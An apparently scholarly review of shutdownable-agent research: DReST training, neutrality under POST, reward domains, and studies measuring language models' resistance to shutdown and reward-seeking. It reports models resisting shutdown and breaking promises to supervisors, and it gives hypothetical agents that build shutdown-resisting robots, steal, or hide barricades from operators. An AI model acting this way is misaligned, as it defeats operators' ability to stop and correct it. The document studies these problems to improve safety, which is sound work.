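Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times. They call each attempt a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

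reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and k is the number of lengths the agent can choose from. N is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length in this meta-episode, so each repetition lowers the reward. The reward is divided by m, the largest total the agent could collect in a run of that length, so that a perfect short run is worth as much as a perfect long one.

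Suppose a training version of the factory offers a short run, in which the agent can make 1 widget, and a long run, in which it can make 3. Let λ be 0.9. In the first mini-episode, the agent chooses the long run and makes all 3 widgets. N is 0 and i is 1, so the exponent is 0 and the reward is 0.9⁰ × 3/3 = 1. In the second mini-episode, its possible rewards include:

| Choice | Exponent | Widgets | Reward |
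|---|---|---|---|
| Long again | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 3 of 3 | 0.95 |
| Long again | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 |
| Short | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 | 1 of 1 | 1.05 |
| Short | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The agent would earn the most reward by making every possible widget and alternating between the lengths, but it can't alternate on purpose because it can't tell which mini-episode it is in or remember the lengths it chose before. Its best policy is to choose a length at random. Over two mini-episodes in which it makes every possible widget, an agent that always picks the same length earns 1.949, while one that tosses a fair coin earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every optimal policy chooses the lengths with equal probability and does as well as possible at each length.

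DReST's domain is a series of runs, although the preferences it is meant to produce concern single runs. Two identical runs can earn different rewards if the agent chose different lengths earlier. In the dial task, adding a record of the past to the state turned a history-dependent goal into an ordinary reward. Adding one here would defeat the purpose, because an agent that could read the record would alternate between lengths with certainty, and Thornley takes having a preference to mean always choosing the same option in a given situation.

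### Experiments with DReST

Experiments with DReST measure an agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of trajectory length, −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an agent that picks each with equal probability. Usefulness is the average share of the available score that the agent obtains, given the length it has chosen.

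Thornley and colleagues first tested the method on very simple agents that collected coins on small grids, where entering a certain square delayed the end of the run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on similar grids, using two standard learning algorithms called PPO and A2C. The default reward was simply proportional to the value of the coins. On grids that the agents had not seen in training, the average scores were:

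| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

DReST raised usefulness by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. The default agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting. These scores don't show that DReST agents collected more coins in total, because usefulness compares each agent only with the best possible run of the length it chose.

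They also fine-tuned language models to choose when they would shut down and how good their work would be. In October 2026, they replaced their earlier language-model results after finding that those results partly depended on the order of the options in the prompts. For the new experiments, they used larger models, randomized the order of the options and had the models reason before answering.

In the revised results, four models trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for the same models trained with the default reward. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would average about 0.90, because the neutrality score is based on just eight answers per prompt. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above, and most of the randomness in the models' choices remained when the options kept the same order.

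A model can choose at random between guaranteed trajectory lengths and still accept lower scores to change its chances of reaching each length. Cullen and colleagues tested for this with lotteries, which the training prompts had not included. In one prompt, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline it because it makes the brief worse at either shutdown time.

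The table gives the percentage of answers that paid to influence shutdown, both in the main test and in a follow-up where paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points:

| Model | Main test, default | Main test, DReST | Small gain, default | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
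| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate by 5 to 20 percentage points in the main test and by 17 to 27 in the follow-up. General randomness doesn't easily explain this, since it would push the rates towards 50%, and two rates fell below 50%. When paying improved the work at one or both shutdown times without harming it at either, the DReST models still paid at least 95% of the time.

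But in the main test, every model still paid in about two thirds of its answers or more, and a neutral agent would never pay. Thornley expects competent agents to meet the conditions under which POST leads to Neutrality, even without special training. Either these models didn't meet some of those conditions, or their training instilled POST too weakly. Developers may therefore have to train for Neutrality directly.

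The prompts also only describe shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on seven other models by inserting shutdown requests into records of partly finished tasks. The most resistant model failed to comply in 11.7% of cases on one set of tasks. Running this test on models before and after DReST training would show whether the training changes how they respond to an actual request.

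### Money pumps and gambles

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the agent can have a full run with 2 widgets and is offered an interrupted run instead. It may accept, because it has no preference between runs of different lengths. It may then swap the interrupted run for a full run with 1 widget, and so end up with 1 widget when it could have had 2 in a run of the same length. If it decides on each swap by tossing a fair coin, this happens in a quarter of cases.

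An agent that foresaw such losses might fill the gaps in its preferences and could then come to prefer longer runs. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself through resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. For example, once it has given up a full run with 2 widgets, it could refuse any full run with fewer. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choice between two options then depends on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that designers only need to know whether an agent can be trained to choose this way.

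This reply shows that money pumps don't force an agent to complete its preferences. Trained agents may not make such plans, though, and Cullen and colleagues' prompts don't test whether they will, since each prompt involves a single decision.

A more serious problem is that neutral agents, like agents with utility indifference, can gain by making shutdown depend on the news they receive. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent earns $2 and then has an even chance of good or bad news. After bad news, it keeps running but earns nothing more. After good news, people will probably shut it down, but if they don't, it earns another $3. The agent can gain by building a robot, before the news arrives, that resists shutdown only if the news is good.

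| Choice | Chance of a long run after bad news | Chance of a long run after good news | Average earned in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

Short runs earn $2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the averages after building it fall to $1 in a short run and $2.33 in a long one, and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects that such arrangements will usually cost enough to deter the agent. When they don't, he expects the cheapest version to be easy for people to notice, because a neutral agent won't pay extra to avoid being caught and shut down.

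However, the cost needed to deter the agent grows with the stakes. If good news were worth $3,000 instead of $3, the robot would raise the average for long runs from $502 to about $1,335, and a cost of $1 would not deter it. A neutral agent leaves the button alone regardless of the stakes only when it can't make its resistance depend on future news.

### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. This person reasons that the authorities will either jail them or not, and that in both cases they would be better off having kept the money, so they shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best within each trajectory length but ignores its power to bring about a longer trajectory, in which it could achieve more.

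In his example, an agent on a grid has two steps but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects every coin, whereas a DReST agent presses it half the time. If the short run offered 1 coin and the long run 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the DReST agent an average of 50.5. Adding coins to the long run can make this difference as large as one likes.

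Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning fails only for people who care which result they get. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, but a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This reply defends the agent's rationality but doesn't help its user, who may much prefer the long run.

Thornley's own example shows how much the user can lose. An agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it isn't shut down afterwards, it earns another $100. People will shut it down with probability 0.01 if it works honestly and 0.99 if it steals. Honest work is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3, but a neutral agent steals because that gives it $1 more at either trajectory length. Thornley answers that people can at least shut this agent down, then retrain it to count theft as a loss. They could repeat this until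 the agent behaves well, provided none of its mistakes does irreparable harm first.

Neutrality also treats good and bad ways of staying on alike. Suppose the widget agent can spend 0.2 widgets' worth of time on quality checks, which would please its operators and lower the chance of shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1. These are the same numbers as for disabling the button, so a neutral agent won't do the checks. To get them done, the designers must reward quality within each run rather than rely on the agent wanting to avoid shutdown.

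Thorstad doubts that this safety tax is justified without better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown when catastrophe threatens. Designers can reduce the tax by scoring more of what they want from a run, but they can't remove it entirely, because an agent that would give up anything for a longer run has a reason to disable its shutdown button.

### Interference other than shutdown

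Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a robot that doesn't care when it is shut down can still have reason to avoid cars. If a car destroys the robot before the signal arrives, the trajectory stays the same length, but the robot achieves nothing for the rest of it. In his example, crossing a busy road gives a robot an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, while waiting gives it 3 for certain. Shutdown comes at step 5 in every case, so the robot compares an average of 2 with 3 and waits.

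Under the same definition, the agent has a reason to resist people who interfere in other ways. Suppose the factory's operators never press the button but lock away the agent's materials with probability 0.4. The agent can reduce this to 0.1 by spending 0.2 widgets' worth of material on a barricade. Every run has the same length, so the agent compares the ordinary averages, 1.2 widgets without the barricade and 1.62 with it, and builds the barricade. It would do the same if the operators planned to cut the power without sending the signal, or to change its goals while it was running.

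People can respond by sending the shutdown signal, and the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to block it. But they have to notice the barricade first, and the agent may have a reason to hide it. If the agent hid it only to avoid shutdown, it would be giving something up for nothing it values. If the operators would instead tear the barricade down and let the agent keep working, hiding it could mean more widgets in a run of the same length. Operators who discover a neutral agent working against them should therefore shut it down before they try to correct anything, and the agent has to expect them to do so.

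## What the domain of a reward says about trained models

POST and most of the other results about shutdown start from an agent whose preferences or reward function we already know. A trained neural network isn't given a goal directly. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make it more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most reward. This process uses reward to select among policies, but what the selected policy pursues, if anything, is a separate question.

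Suppose developers train a network in the factory with a reward of 1 per widget, and nobody presses the button during training. Networks with three different goals (making widgets, getting a high number on the counter or pleasing their operators) could all behave identically and earn the same reward. When someone first asks the network to stop, refusing would serve either of the first two goals but not the third. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that AI systems in general can behave identically in training and still produce radically different results in deployment.

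### Whether trained agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will probably not care mainly about reward. He imagines a person who trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. If an AI that cares about rubbish later discovers what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because doing so would only make it more inclined to press it again. It may even avoid the button because, like Hibbard's agent, it judges any change to itself by its present aims.

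This removes one motive for tampering, but Turner quotes a colleague, Quintin Pope, who expects such an AI to want control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from using it to change the AI's values. The AI also has the usual reason to stay on.

Turner's second claim is that a reward function only determines how training changes the network. He thinks it shouldn't be read as a utility function, because it doesn't express how good anything is. On this view, the domain of a reward determines what can trigger a change, but the network may end up valuing something else. A reward for the final state could produce a network that cares about its own actions, or the reverse.

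This is why Turner came to regard his theorems as practically irrelevant to alignment. In a 2023 note added to his original post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but badly unrealistic about what reward functions do, and preferred his later work on retargetability. Turner and colleagues had left extending the results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

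Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training should produce policies that seek reward, because it selects policies that earn a lot of it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as much. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly care about other things.

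Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will come to favour the first policy. Turner's reply holds only if reward and task match perfectly. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that when people supply the ratings, an AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

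Small differences in reward could matter over a long training run. Suppose the factory's counter accepts a few defective widgets, so that a policy aimed at sound widgets averages 100 and one aimed at the count averages 102. In a crude model where each round of training multiplies a policy's weight by its score, the second policy gains 2% on the first per round and leads by about 1,000 to 1 after 350 rounds. Byrnes notes that in real training, an algorithm may favour a policy for other reasons, such as regularisation (a penalty on large or complicated networks), even if another policy earns slightly more. Richard Ngo adds that an agent may settle on goals other than reward because it never explores the situations in which pursuing those goals would fail to maximise reward.

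Turner's argument also fits robots trained from scratch better than it fits language models, which learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. He said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, partly because of this earlier learning, but he still predicts that standard training won't produce an agent that mainly pursues its reward signal.

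In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the opposite. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

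| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied.

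These results count against assuming that trained models ignore the reward process. They don't show that o3 was what Turner calls a reward optimiser, a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also includes pleasing the grader for the sake of some other goal. Either kind of model would probably accept shutdown if it believed a grader would reward that, whatever reward function its developers had actually used.

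### What developers score

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes giving a single reward at the end of an episode as standard practice for language models. An episode is usually one response or one completed task, such as repairing a program. Some methods, such as MONA, score individual steps instead.

A single reward given at the end of a task can still have different domains. If a program only runs tests on the finished code, the reward depends on the final state. If a grader reads the whole transcript, the reward depends on the action-observation history, so it can penalise a model that ignored an earlier request to stop.

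Redwood Research considers several goals that a model might take from training of this kind. If a model adopted one of them literally, it would have these reasons for and against accepting shutdown:

| Goal | Shutdown during the task | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|
| High reward for this task, scored on the result | Resist if unfinished work scores nothing | No reason to resist |
| High reward for this task, scored on the transcript | Depends on how the grader scores resistance | No reason to resist |
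| High return on the present action, with one reward at the end | Resist, as for the whole task | No reason to resist |
| High score for the present step alone | No reason to resist, unless the score depends on later steps | No reason to resist |
| Continued use of the model | Comply if refusing would lead developers to withdraw it | Resist replacement |

The third goal leads to the same behavior as the first, although it looks narrower. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action in the task has that reward as its return. The factory agent would therefore disable the button, as the myopic agent did when its reward for step 1 was the number of widgets expected over the whole run.

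What counts as "this task" may also be unclear to the model. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. A model that treated its whole deployment as one long episode could lose something from shutdown at any point. After training there may be no reward, and the model might then act as if it were still in training. Redwood Research doesn't expect real models to have such clear-cut goals, so the table is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what a model will do.

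### Many goals that fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the counting argument to the reward functions an agent might have learned. It assumes that the agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's action was best in each state it visited during training.

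In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training data equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

A trained agent may reach an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. For any goal in the set that favours shutdown here, we can make a new goal by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can return to repeatedly. Training never involved either state, so the new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one.

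The swap reverses the agent's choice because, in the model, the agent receives the reward for being off only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. Suppose being off is worth 5 and a new workshop is worth 0.3 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that enters the workshop immediately and stays there collects a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, so it prefers to shut down. After the swap, staying in the workshop is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and being off is worth 0.3.

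If n states allow such a swap, at least n goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown, a share of at least n/(n + 1). A state qualifies if its expected number of visits, discounted for delay, exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a workshop that the agent reaches after one step and never leaves counts as 9 visits, so it qualifies. With a factor of 0.5, it counts as exactly 1 and doesn't qualify. Patient agents therefore have more goals that favour staying on.

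Krakovna and Kramar assume finitely many states and actions, non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state from training. They also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set.

Thorstad argues against this last assumption. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If experience placed no limits on behaviour in new situations, this person would be as likely to steal the snake as to leave it. But people learn what theft is, and language models also learn general features of situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. Similarly, a model may recognise a new shutdown request as the kind of request it should honour.

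I think the n/(n + 1) figure therefore fails as a forecast, but the underlying problem remains because an agent can generalise from the wrong feature. The CoinRun agent generalised across levels, but it had learned to reach the end rather than to get the coin. A model trained only on tasks that nobody interrupts could learn "finish the task" or "do what people ask", and we couldn't tell which from its training record. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety.

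### How language models respond to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when shutdown interrupts a task. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

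An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left its rate at 67%. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, its rate fell to 2%.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined a similar test in 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they used a stricter measure, under which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. Pausing to look around first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

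| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how to respond to a shutdown warning | 7% |
| It must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked in all 500 runs with each of two other models, o3 and o4-mini. Even with no failures in these 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation. The model had one instruction to finish the problems and another to let itself be shut down, and it was unclear which mattered more.

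A commenter replied that the model still reasoned as Omohundro predicted, recognizing that shutdown would stop it from finishing, but gave more weight to a clear instruction. Both accounts fit the results. The first row of the table of literal goals also fits, since the model resisted shutdown during the task and complied once it had finished. An agent that simply tries to carry out its instructions would do the same, so this pattern doesn't show whether the model cares about reward.

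ShutdownMod covers a wider range of tasks. Biyani and colleagues drew 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-chat, which records real developers working with AI. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each record. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. A smaller set of tests left out the signature and every other sign of who had sent the request. The table gives the percentage of responses that failed to comply:

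| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Some failures to comply were reasonable caution. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22% put the task first. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, while Qwen stopped for none. A low non-compliance rate in the table can therefore partly reflect a willingness to stop for anyone. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply,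 since 61% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

If models were pursuing a reward for finished work, they should resist shutdown least when finishing has lost its value. In the main tests, non-compliance was lowest in all three collections when the request announced that the task was cancelled. But without signatures, it was lowest when the order came from a human overseer, so the results only weakly suggest that models pursue such a reward.

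ShutdownMod doesn't test whether models would act to prevent a request from being sent. It also tests only goals given in the models' instructions, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a model with a harmful goal acquired in training might resist more.

None of these three studies varies what the reward scores while keeping the task the same. The models differ in size, data and training method as well as in their rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward's domain. The largest changes came from rewording the instructions or removing the signature, which doesn't change a model's training. The DReST and MONA experiments come closer, since they trained the same kind of agent on the same tasks with different rewards. But the DReST prompts only described shutdown, and the closest thing to an off switch in the MONA experiments was a camera on a small grid.

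A direct test would be to train three copies of one model on the same tasks, scoring one on its finished work, another on its whole transcript and the third step by step. All three would then receive the requests from ShutdownMod. Højmark and colleagues' method could also be used to compare copies that believe the grader rewards stopping when asked with copies that believe it rewards finishing. If only the second comparison showed a difference, a model's beliefs about its grader would predict its response to shutdown better than the domain of the reward that trained it.
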